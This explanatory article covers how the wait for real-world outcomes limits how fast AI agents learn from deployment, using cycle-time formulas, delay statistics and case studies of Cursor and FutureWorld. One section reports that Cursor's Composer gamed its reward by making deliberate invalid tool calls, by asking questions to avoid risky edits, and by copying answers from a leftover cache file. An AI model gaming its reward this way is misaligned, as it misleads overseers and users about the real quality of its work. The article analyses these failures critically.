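# Feedback latency: how waiting for real-work outcomes limits how fast AI agents learn from deployment

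## How an agent learns from deployment and where the time goes

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, and chooses each action based on the result of the last. Most agents now run on a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Deployment is the stage after training and release, when the model does work for users. Developers could in principle train the next version on the results of that work, but mostly they don't. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), developers usually train a model on human annotations or in simulated environments and ship it as a fixed product, which then gains nothing from the tasks it performs.

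To learn from deployment, an agent needs to know the outcomes of its work, which often arrive later. Feedback latency is the time from the end of the agent's work until its outcome is known. It ranges from minutes to a year, and more computing power does not shorten the wait for something like a customer's decision. This wait, plus the time a developer needs for everything else between versions, limits how many times a year the agent can improve from its own results.

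### One change, four outcomes

Suppose a software company subscribes to a coding agent, and an engineer there asks it to fix a fault in the billing program. The agent works for half an hour, edits four files and runs the project's tests, which finish in minutes. The engineer reads the edit and keeps or reverts it within the hour. Three months later an invoice comes out wrong, and someone traces the bug to that edit. After a year the company decides whether to renew its subscription. (These are round numbers for illustration; measured delays vary a good deal.)

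All four outcomes come from the same half hour of work, and they can conflict. The edit may pass every test, satisfy the engineer and still corrupt invoices in the spring. The later outcomes are closer to what the company is paying for, but they are noisier, since a renewal also depends on the price and on hundreds of other edits. Other kinds of work produce similar signals. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, mention whether a customer accepted a proposed solution, whether a worker had to edit the agent's draft before sending it, and whether finished work passed its compliance checks.

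### From an outcome to a new version

An agent's policy is its current way of choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the possible actions, given the present situation and everything that has happened so far. In a language-model agent, the weights have the most influence on that distribution, but the written instructions and any stored memory also affect it, so a developer can change the policy without changing the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how agents learn from experience, accordingly counts an update to the weights, to the state an agent keeps outside them, or to both.

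A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, recorded step by step. Here, the record consists of the files the agent opened, the commands it ran, their output, and the final edit. The reward is a number that scores the rollout. Somebody has to decide how to turn an outcome into a number, for instance 1 for an edit the engineer keeps and 0 for one the engineer reverts.

Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that trains a policy on rewards, then turns rollouts and scores into an update of the weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook known for short as the RLHF Book, gives the common form of the calculation:

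$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in situation s. The gradient term, ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s), is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. Ψ is a score for how well things turned out, often the reward minus the average reward of comparable attempts. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. A developer can compute the gradient term as soon as the agent stops work, but can't compute Ψ until the outcome is known, which takes three months for the billing bug.

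A verifiable reward nearly eliminates the wait because a program computes the score immediately, though nobody can write such a program for the customer's renewal. Lambert describes the usual scheme, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs unit tests, small checks that feed known inputs to the new code and compare the results with the expected outputs. Training samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model's weights to make the correct ones more likely, and repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same few questions.

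An update produces new weights, but users meet them only once the developer has tested and released them. From then on the released version does the work and generates the next rollouts. Rollouts from the current version are on-policy data; rollouts from an older version, or from a different model, are off-policy. This matters because the formula above assumes that the actions came from the policy under training, and some of what an older version did the present one would no longer do. A little slack is normal. Exact on-policy training is substantially slower, Lambert notes, and the designers of large training systems presume that nearly on-policy data is good enough. (Usage also varies: the RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix records a looser sense in which anything written by the same edition of a model counts as on-policy.)

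A wait of three months is more than a little slack. If the developer releases improved versions in the meantime, the rollout behind the billing bug will be several versions old by the time anyone can score it. Releasing nothing keeps the data on-policy, but then the agent doesn't improve during those three months.

### The four parts of a cycle

Dong and colleagues lay out the loop in order. The deployed model works on the user's side, and the developer collects its rollouts. On the developer's servers the model extracts lessons from them, and training writes those lessons into the weights. The new version goes back to the users, and its rollouts start the next round. The experiments used two text-based games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, which return a description of the result after every move, so there was nothing to wait for. In ordinary work there is, and the wait needs a term of its own.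 The cycle time T runs from the moment a version starts work to the release of a version trained on the outcomes of that work:

$$T = d + w + p + r$$

- d is the time the agent spends doing the task.
- w is the feedback latency, the wait for the outcome.
- p is the time to collect the data and train on it.
- r is the time to test the new version and release it.

When a coding agent trains on verifiable rewards, d is much larger than w. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, timed 7,680 rollouts. The agent took an average of 2,308 seconds, about 38 minutes, to finish a task. Scoring the result took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on whether the system ran the tests or used one of two trained checking models. *Dockerless* proposes a slower, more careful checker, but even that checker took only 7.2% of the time per rollout.

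Engineers who tune such training systems write similar sums. *Conduit* (2026), a paper on moving data through distributed reinforcement learning, models the time for one iteration as the time to produce and take in rollouts plus the time to deliver training batches and update the model. This sum leaves out w, which is fine as long as a program scores each rollout immediately.

Release, r, involves several steps when a company does it carefully. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes an evaluation that allows comparison with earlier versions, a search for regressions in capability, safety and cost, and then a staged release that can be rolled back. Tablan and colleagues list the new round of evaluation and safety checks among the costs that many organisations find prohibitive, which is one reason those organisations rarely change their agents' weights.

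Tablan and colleagues' own method leaves the weights unchanged. After each conversation, the agent writes a short rule to an external memory that it can search in later ones. On a set of simulated banking tasks, a one-bit verdict of success or failure raised the success rate of the model Mistral Large to 1.6 times its baseline. When the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the rate rose to 2.6 times the baseline. Learning through memory can make p and r very small, but it doesn't reduce w. The benchmark's evaluator gave its verdict as soon as a conversation ended, whereas the everyday equivalents that Tablan and colleagues name, such as a customer confirming that the problem is solved or a reviewer signing off, arrive at no fixed time.

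### How many cycles fit in a year

If each cycle must finish before the next begins, and T is in days, a year holds

$$N = \frac{365}{T}$$

useful update cycles. A useful update cycle is an update based on outcomes of work done by the previously updated version, so that each update can build on the last. It is a stricter count than the number of times the weights change. A developer can take a thousand small training steps on one batch of rollouts, but all thousand rest on evidence about how a single version behaved. What happens when the agent tries its new habits on real tasks stays unknown until the new version has done some work and the outcomes are in.

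*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta et al., 2020) uses the term "deployment efficiency" for learning with few deployments. An algorithm that deploys a policy I times and collects B samples each time uses I × B samples but only I deployments, so it can be efficient in one and wasteful in the other. Standard methods at the time changed the data-collecting policy hundreds to millions of times while learning a task, whereas the paper's method needed only five to ten deployments on simulated robots. Larger batches can't always replace additional deployments, however. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, without additional assumptions, no algorithm can limit the number of deployments it needs to a constant.

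In the billing bug example, the developer might treat an edit as good once ninety days have passed without a bug, so w is 90 days. If work, training and release together take ten hours, T is 90.4 days and N is about 4.04. If the developer buys enough hardware to cut the ten hours to one, N rises to 4.05. Even if those three parts took no time, N would be under 4.06.

For the kept edit, by contrast, if w is one hour and the rest of the cycle takes four, T is five hours and N is about 1,750. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, puts the whole cycle at about five hours, with user feedback arriving within an hour of a suggested edit. The 1,750 is an upper limit, since it assumes that the cycles run day and night and that every new version passes its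 tests. Most of this cycle goes on training and release, so faster engineering can shorten it considerably.

| Outcome | Wait (w) | The rest (d + p + r) | Cycles a year (N) | N if the rest takes half as long | N if the wait is half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps the edit | 1 hour | 4 hours | 1,752 | 2,920 | 1,947 |
| Bug in production | 90 days | 10 hours | 4.04 | 4.05 | 8.04 |
| Customer renews | 365 days | 10 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

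Shortening any part of the cycle by 1% raises N by roughly 1% multiplied by that part's share of T. The wait makes up 99.5% of the cycle for the production bug and 20% for the kept edit.

These shares can shift as agents change. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would be judging a complete result. If this added three hours to the five-hour cycle, N would fall from about 1,750 to about 1,100, even if the training system stayed the same.

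### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long each outcome takes to arrive, and throughput is how many outcomes arrive per day. A popular agent has very high throughput, but this does not necessarily make up for the delay.

Suppose an update needs 100,000 scored edits. At 10,000 edits a day, the developer needs ten days to gather them, which count toward p. At a million a day, gathering them takes under two and a half hours. With a ninety-day wait and ten hours for everything else, this hundredfold growth in use raises N from 3.6 to 4.0. Further growth adds very little, because almost all of the remaining T is w. The wrong invoice turns up no sooner when the agent gains customers, because they don't add to the number of people running that one company's billing program.

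Higher throughput makes each update more reliable, because live feedback is noisy. Jackson and colleagues report that they need large batches to see progress even with on-policy data, so each of their cycles uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). A year of renewals may not give a small deployment enough data for even one good update, while a large deployment gets plenty of data but still gets it a year late.

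Multiplying the two quantities gives the number of rollouts still awaiting an outcome. At a million edits a day and a ninety-day wait, that is 90 million at any moment. The developer doesn't have to sit idle until those outcomes arrive, although the formula for N assumes so. Gazi and colleagues point out that the developer can analyze one batch while the deployed system gathers the next, but then not every update will be based on the results of the one before.

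## How long real outcomes take to arrive

A bug in one of the billing agent's edits may surface the next morning, and a bug in another after three years. The feedback latency of "a bug in production" is therefore a distribution, which statisticians write as

$$F(w) = P(D \le w)$$

Here D is the delay of a single outcome, and F(w) is the share of outcomes known after a wait w. If F(30 days) is 0.6, a developer who waits thirty days sees six of every ten bugs that will ever turn up. The share still outstanding, 1 − F(w), is the survival function. The hazard is the rate at which those outstanding outcomes arrive at time w. A constant hazard gives the exponential distribution,

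$$F(w) = 1 - e^{-w/\mu}$$

where μ is the mean delay. Half the outcomes then arrive within 0.69μ. Real delays often have a hazard that falls with time, so many outcomes come quickly and a few come extremely late.

Researchers who study data streams call this delay verification latency. In their setting, a program makes predictions continuously and learns the right answers, called labels (such as "defective" or "clean"), afterwards. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines the latency as the time between an example's arrival and its label's arrival, and allows it to be infinite for labels that never come. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) uses "null latency" for labels that arrive instantly, which most research on stream-based active learning assumes. A verifiable reward comes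 close to null latency.

Infinite delays, where the outcome never arrives, are common in agent work, and the agent's own output causes some of them. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of a lender that learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If an engineer reverts an agent's edit within the hour, nobody will learn whether it would have corrupted an invoice.

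### The shape of the delay for five outcomes

**Advertising conversions.** Many advertisers pay only when a click leads to a purchase or some other agreed action, called a conversion, so the industry carefully records how long conversions take. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, noted that a conversion can come up to a month after the user saw the ad. In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, over 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a thirty-day period, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). An exponential curve can't fit this pattern, because one that reached 58.7% after a day would reach 90% during the third day, whereas an even spread reaches 90% around day 23. The thirty-day limit is partly a convention. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*,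 gave a range of delays from a few milliseconds to months.

**Card chargebacks.** A chargeback is a refund that a bank forces on a merchant after a cardholder disputes a payment. An agent that approves orders would learn from chargebacks which orders were fraudulent. Prati and de Faria mention that confirmation takes weeks, but they give this as an example, not a measurement. Even a large merchant probably learns very little in the first few days, because the cardholder has to notice the payment and dispute it before the bank can act.

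**Resolved support tickets.** Some vendors of AI support agents charge for each ticket the agent resolves. Customers often leave without confirming that the answer worked, so contracts typically count a ticket as resolved after a set period without a reply. For a silent customer, the delay is exactly that period, and F jumps from 0 to 1 when it ends. The vendor can then charge for the ticket, but nobody necessarily knows yet whether the answer worked. The customer may have given up, or may come back a week later with the same problem.

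**Software defects** take far longer to surface, and the delay varies widely even within one program. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues studied ten open-source projects and traced defects back to the changes that introduced them. The time until someone had reported and fixed the defect ranged from one day to 4,210 days, about eleven and a half years. The median was 15 days in the project Brackets and 416.5 days in Spring Integration. In Tomcat, a web server, a quarter of the defects were found within 11 days, half within 201 days and three quarters within 871 days.

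The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a much larger record. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often name the earlier change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 such pairs. The mean delay between introducing a bug and fixing it was 2.1 years, and the median was 0.7. Developers fixed 57% of the bugs within a year, but 13.5% lasted at least five years and 4.2% lasted at least ten. An exponential distribution with the same mean would have fewer bugs fixed in the first year (38%), but also fewer lasting beyond five years (9%) or ten (under 1%).

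Security vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit, last even longer. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in eleven projects and found a mean lifetime of 1,501 days and a median of 1,078. Here the exponential distribution does fit well, up to about 4,200 days, and it implies that developers fix 6% of vulnerabilities within ninety days and 22% within a year. Project means range from 758 days for the browser Chromium to 3,169 for the network tool Tcpdump.

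All three studies count only defects that somebody eventually found and fixed, so the true delays are longer. Most of the code also predates coding agents. Bugs in agents' code could take more or less time to surface, so the curves above are at best a first guess.

**Subscription renewal.** Under an annual contract, the wait for the customer's decision ranges from 365 days for work done on the first day of the term to one day for work done the day before renewal. If the agent works at a steady rate all year, F(w) is a straight line from 0 to 1 and the average wait is about six months. All of that customer's rollouts get the same outcome on the same day, but a developer with many customers on staggered contracts receives some renewal decisions every week.

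### "No bug yet" and "no bug"

A bug leaves a dated record only when someone finds it, so an edit with no reported bugs may be sound or may contain a fault that nobody has run into. Statisticians call such an edit's record right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event, in this case the discovery of a bug, had its full chance to happen.

Censoring makes the average bug lifetimes in Qu's kernel figures misleading. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8, but a bug from 2022 can't have lasted ten years by January 2026, as Qu points out, and the slow ones are still missing from the average. Qu prefers the share found within one year, which rose from 0% to 69%. That comparison is also doubtful, because a rate of exactly zero is hard to believe. Kernel developers probably seldom tagged their fixes in 2010, so bugs they fixed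 quickly would be missing from the data.

The same mistake can make a new agent version look better than it is. In the ten projects Cabral and colleagues studied, 17% to 28% of changes introduced a defect. Suppose the billing agent's rate is 20% and the delays are exponential with a mean of 30 days. About 4% of a version's edits would have a known bug one week after release, and 19% would after ninety days. A developer who compares last week's version with last quarter's would see 4% against 19% and might conclude that the agent has improved, though both versions introduce defects at the same rate. Leaving out the edits with no reported bug doesn't help, since every edit that remains is a failure.

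Chapelle's solution, which he developed for ads, is to estimate two things together: whether the event will ever happen, and how long it takes if it does. Let p be the probability that an edit contains a bug that will eventually surface, and let λ be the rate at which such bugs surface, so that the mean delay is 1/λ. Both can depend on the features of the case, such as how many files the agent changed. An edit whose bug appeared after a delay d contributes

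$$p \, \lambda e^{-\lambda d}$$

to the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model. An edit that has gone a time e without a bug contributes

$$(1 - p) + p \, e^{-\lambda e}$$

The first term covers the edits that are sound, and the second covers those whose bug has yet to appear. Fitting the model means finding the p and λ that make the whole record most probable. Once the developer has them, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a quiet edit is faulty after all:

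$$P(\text{bug} \mid \text{none after } e) = \frac{p \, e^{-\lambda e}}{1 - p + p \, e^{-\lambda e}}$$

With the numbers above, the chance that an edit has a bug starts at 20% and falls to 16.5% after a week without one, 8.4% after thirty days and 1.2% after ninety. A week without a bug is very weak evidence that an edit is sound. A training program can use these probabilities directly or follow the rougher rule in Chapelle's abstract, which counts a case as negative once the elapsed time exceeds the predicted delay and discards it while it is too early to tell.

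Safari and colleagues report that the model is slow to fit. They propose fitting the simple model that treats "not yet" as "no", then correcting its estimate for the delays. When all the edits are the same age, the correction is a division. If 12.6% of edits have shown a bug after thirty days, and 63.2% of bugs surface by then, the true rate is 12.6 / 0.632, or about 20%.

The exponential assumption is also often wrong, as Chapelle's own data showed. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that the real delays were often periodic and that the shape of their distribution varied from case to case. Their model builds the hazard from many small bumps along the time axis, with heights that depend on the ad and the user. Fitting it alternates between estimating how likely each unconverted click is to convert later and refitting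 the model with those estimates. On real advertising data, their model predicted conversions better than the exponential one.

Whichever delay curve is used, early data can't distinguish an agent with few bugs that surface quickly from one with many bugs that surface slowly. For waits much shorter than the mean delay, the share of edits with a known bug is approximately pλw, so the data determine only the product of p and λ. Suppose one agent has a 20% bug rate and a 30-day mean delay, and another has a 40% rate and a 60-day mean. After a week, 4.2% of the first agent's edits and 4.4% of the second's have a known bug. After ninety days, the figures are 19% and 31%. To tell the agents apart sooner, a developer has to use the delay curve from older versions and assume that the new version's bugs take just as long to surface.

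That assumption is riskier for an agent than for an ad. Safari and colleagues list a fixed conversion probability among the conditions of Chapelle's model. Training is meant to change how likely an agent is to produce a bug, and an update may well also change the kind of bug and therefore the delay.

### Choosing the outcome window

Most systems use a simpler outcome window, a fixed time W after which the system treats the outcome as known. If no bug has appeared by then, the edit counts as clean. A longer window gives more accurate labels but fewer useful update cycles. The table assumes exponentially distributed delays with a mean of 30 days and a 20% bug rate, and excludes the rest of the cycle.

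| Outcome window | Eventual bugs seen in time | "Clean" labels that are wrong | Cycles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 16.5% | 52 |
| 30 days | 63% | 8.4% | 12 |
| 90 days | 95% | 1.2% | 4 |

Waiting 30 days instead of 7 triples the share of bugs seen but cuts the number of cycles a year from 52 to 12. Waiting 90 days instead of 30 raises that share by half and cuts the number of cycles to four. If each cycle also included ten hours for work, training and release, a 7-day wait would allow 49 cycles a year instead of 52.

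For exponential delays, the window needed to see a share q of the events is

$$W = -\mu \ln(1 - q)$$

so 95% takes three times the mean delay and 99% takes 4.6 times. With a mean of 1,501 days, as for the vulnerabilities, a 95% window would last more than twelve years. No developer will wait that long, so an agent that learns from live outcomes will learn about most of its security flaws late or not at all. For the ad conversions, on the other hand, one day already captures more than half, and a developer who waits the full month gains the rest at the cost of a badly outdated model.

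Cabral and colleagues, whose program predicts which software changes will turn out defective, waited 90 days before labeling a change clean. They chose 90 days because the median delay in finding a defect was below or close to that in eight of their ten projects. Roughly half the defects in those projects therefore surfaced in time. At a 20% defect rate, about one in nine changes labeled clean would still be defective. In the Spring Integration project, only slightly more than a quarter of defects appeared within 90 days.

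They didn't use a longer period because old examples can also be misleading. Projects change, and a pattern that predicted defects a year ago may no longer do so. Cabral and colleagues cite work by McIntosh and Kamei, who found that defect predictors lose significant accuracy after one year and recommended training on changes from the past 90 days. For an agent, the equivalent is training on off-policy data.

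Cabral and colleagues label a change as defective as soon as someone finds a defect in it, and wait 90 days only before labelling a change clean. If a defect turns up in a change already labelled clean, they correct the label and train on it again. This distorts the mix of training examples, because defective changes get their labels sooner than clean ones. The measured defect rate also changes whenever the delays change. In one project, Camel, it fell from around 40% to under 10% over the years. Cabral and colleagues suggest that the software may have matured, or that people found defects faster in the early years. A developer who sees an agent's bug rate fall would likewise not know whether the agent's work had improved or people were taking longer to find its bugs.

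### When the bad outcomes come last

A short window does the most damage when one way of working fails sooner than another. Suppose the billing agent has two ways to fix a fault. It can rewrite the calculation, which introduces a bug 15% of the time, but any such bug breaks something obvious and surfaces after 10 days on average. Or it can patch over the symptom, which introduces a bug 30% of the time, in rare cases that take 120 days on average to come up. (The numbers are invented, and both delays are exponential.)

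| Edits with a known bug after | Rewrite | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| 30 days | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| 90 days | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| All time | 15.0% | 30.0% |

The patch's true bug rate is twice that of the alternative, but its measured rate is less than a quarter as high after a week and half as high after a month. The two measured rates are equal at about day 83. If bugs are counted over any shorter window, reinforcement learning will make the agent patch more often, which will raise its true bug rate while lowering its measured one.

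More data would make this worse, because the error is a bias and a larger sample would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. Edits whose bugs surface late receive better scores than they deserve, so each update makes the agent more likely to produce such edits, even if it knows nothing about the window. As the share of bugs that surface late grows, the old estimate of F becomes too optimistic, and a window that used to catch 63% of bugs catches fewer.

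Real code contains many slow bugs like this. In Qu's data, race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap in an unlucky order, took 5.1 years on average to find, while null-pointer errors, which usually crash the program, took 2.2 years. One memory leak lasted from August 2006 to August 2025, and triggering it required running a particular test in a loop for about twenty minutes. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference between types of vulnerability within Linux, Chromium or Firefox, but they used broader categories and looked only at security flaws. An agent trained with a ninety-day window would get plenty of practice at avoiding crashes but very little at avoiding leaks and races.

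If good outcomes take longer to arrive than bad ones, the error goes the other way. Someone may buy a sofa three weeks after seeing an ad for it, but a one-day window records the ad as a failure. Training then favours ads for impulse purchases. A support agent with a short inactivity period has the same problem as the billing agent, because an answer that sends the customer away for a week scores as well as one that resolves the issue.

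Correcting the labels later, as Cabral and colleagues do, doesn't fix the versions of the agent already trained on the wrong labels. With a seven-day window and a quick release, the billing agent would receive eleven updates that favoured patching before the first batch of edits reached day 83.

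## Systems that already learn from live outcomes

Developers who already train on live outcomes have chosen outcomes that arrive quickly. The code editor Cursor scores its models on what users do within the hour, and a forecasting system called FutureWorld uses only questions about events due the next day. Some other agents keep their weights fixed and write down a lesson after each task, so the update itself is almost instant. None of these systems has yet had to deal with delays like those of a production bug, but their cycles show what takes up the time when the wait for outcomes is short.

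### Cursor Tab

Cursor first tried live training on Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The user either presses the Tab key to accept it or carries on typing, so the outcome arrives within seconds. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the traffic at over 400 million requests a day. They describe a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

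$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A policy that maximises this reward will show nothing when the odds are worse than that, so Cursor doesn't need a separate model to filter out weak suggestions. (The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.)

The usual formula for updating a model assumes data from the current version, but right after an update, all the recorded suggestions come from the previous one. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users and collect data from it before training again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests at the average rate. Because there is almost no wait for outcomes, the time needed for release and collection limits how often Cursor can update the model. At 1.5 hours per update, it could make at most about 5,800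 updates a year, whereas most other providers, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, give users a new model every few months.

C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting model to 12 September 2025. The model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. That works out to almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the suggestions Tab stopped showing were mostly ones that users would have rejected. The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the code was good, since a programmer can accept a line with a bug in it.

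### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer carries out whole tasks, so a single keypress can't show what the user thought of the result. Instead, software in the editor records how people respond to the agent's work, and a data pipeline turns those responses into rewards. The training system then calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights. Cursor tests the new version for regressions, using its own benchmark, CursorBench, among other tests. If the version passes, Cursor ships it to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

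Jackson and colleagues report a five-hour cycle. Waiting for feedback takes up only a small part of it, so its length depends mostly on data collection, training, testing and release.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues think that this works very well. They add live data because simulating a computer that runs commands is fairly easy, but simulating the user who directs the agent and judges its work is much harder.

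To measure the benefit, they ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The test involved Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time to respond | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues report them without margins of error. They also don't define how long an edit must last to count as persistent. The first two measures are close to what the live rewards already capture, so improving them is good evidence that the loop works but much weaker evidence that the code will hold up three months later.

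The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, asking the user a question might help when the agent does it in 5% of tasks but annoy people at 50%. Training on data from when questions were rare would keep encouraging them long after they had become a nuisance. The problem would soon show up in data from the current version.

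Noisy feedback requires large batches, which take longer to collect and so lengthen the training cycle. Cursor has enough users to collect them quickly. If a batch takes Cursor an hour, an editor with a hundredth of the traffic would need about four days to collect a batch of the same size.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer twice learned to protect its reward without doing better work. The first case involved tool calls, the requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so training discouraged failed attempts but not invalid calls. Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail.

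Suppose, for illustration, that a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then gives an average reward of −0.4, while a broken call gives 0. A broken call therefore gives a higher average reward on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a reply without an edit could not lose points for bad code. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but its designers chose the threshold at which doing nothing becomes the better option. A quirk in Composer's reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of replies with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the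 problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users have work to finish and will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. This is only partly convincing. Monitoring caught the clarifying questions, and a user who receives a sensible-looking question has little reason to complain. Users can also object only to what they notice while the feedback is still being gathered, so nobody would object in time if Composer learned to write billing code that fails after three months.

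A short cycle does make it faster to fix a faulty reward. When Cursor corrects one, it can see the effect on the next version the same day. A developer who relies on outcomes that take ninety days can try about four such corrections a year.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to give rarer but clearer feedback. But feedback on a whole task covers many more actions, and it is hard to work out which of them deserve the credit or blame. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an agent makes one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls, the final reward hardly changes.

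Composer 2.5's training therefore added feedback at the point of the mistake. The training system inserts a short hint there, such as a list of available tools, and computes how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. It then adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the hint move towards its probabilities with the hint. The method doesn't require an outcome, because the error message is already in the rollout. But it works only for mistakes that someone can recognise without knowing how the work turned out, which rules out most production bugs.

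Cursor's newer announcements are mainly about tasks whose results can be checked quickly. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it and pass the original tests. The model gamed these tasks too, for instance by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

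SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the newer models are called Grok. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes reinforcement learning on a wide range of agent tasks, and its *Présentation de Grok 4.7* describes a longer run weighted towards problems that take many hours. None of these three announcements mentions training on live user responses, so it is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. The editor was also renamed Grok Build at the end of November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

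### FutureWorld

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system built around real-world outcomes that no amount of computing power can reveal early. Every day, the system draws about 2,000 candidate questions from a pool of 72 websites. Each question is about whether a particular event will happen, such as the high in Dallas falling between 84 and 85°F on a given date. A language model filters out questions that are trivial, unsafe or impossible to settle from public evidence. The system then picks 500 that cover a balanced range of subjects.

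At 20:00 the agent receives the questions. It makes four separate attempts at each one and must search the web at least once before answering with a probability. The system stores every attempt with the reward blank. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up what happened, fills in the rewards and trains the model on the completed records.

The reward is the negative of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

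$$r = -(\hat{\pi} - z)^2$$

Here π̂ is the agent's probability, and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. An answer that isn't a valid probability earns −1. If the event's true probability is q, the average reward is

$$-(\hat{\pi} - q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

which is highest when the agent reports exactly q, so an agent gains nothing on average by exaggerating its confidence. A single outcome can still mislead. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, and on those occasions a reckless forecast of 80% scores far better than the correct one. The errors average out only over many questions.

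The wait for outcomes limits how fast this loop runs. Han and colleagues set the length of that wait by choosing questions that should resolve the next day. Training runs on two graphics processors, and adding more wouldn't shorten the wait for the Dallas temperature. Release takes no time because the model has no customers.

New questions go out at 20:00, half an hour before the previous day's outcomes come in. If the agent starts forecasting at once, it makes Tuesday's forecasts before it has learned from Monday's. The model trains on the outcomes of Monday's forecasts later on Tuesday evening, and the updated version makes its first forecasts on Wednesday. The model can't train on the outcomes of those forecasts until Thursday, two days after the update. One cycle starts and another finishes every day, so there are still about 365 updates a year, but each one trains the model on forecasts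 made by its previous version. Sending out the new questions after the update would cut the lag to one day and keep the data on-policy.

Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights, for eight consecutive days. They saved a version of each model after each day, then tested all nine versions, including the untrained original, on the same 500 questions on the same day. Some days are easier to forecast than others, so testing each version on its own day would have made it hard to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the questions. Accuracy generally rose from version to version, and the Brier score and calibration improved. Better calibration means that events given a 70% chance came closer to happening 70% of the time. The gains extended to most subjects.

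The models also improved on a separate daily test with multiple-choice and numerical questions, which were not in their training. On some days, a trained model beat a far larger system, GPT-5.4 with web search.

It is less certain what the models learned. Han and colleagues let the agents look at prediction markets, websites that publish the crowd's odds on future events, and acknowledge that this could be a substantial advantage. Some of the improvement could come from learning to find and copy those odds. Some could also come from learning the answer format, which small models often get wrong, since the penalty of −1 would quickly correct those errors. Neither possibility would undermine the main result that a reward filled in a day late can still train a model.

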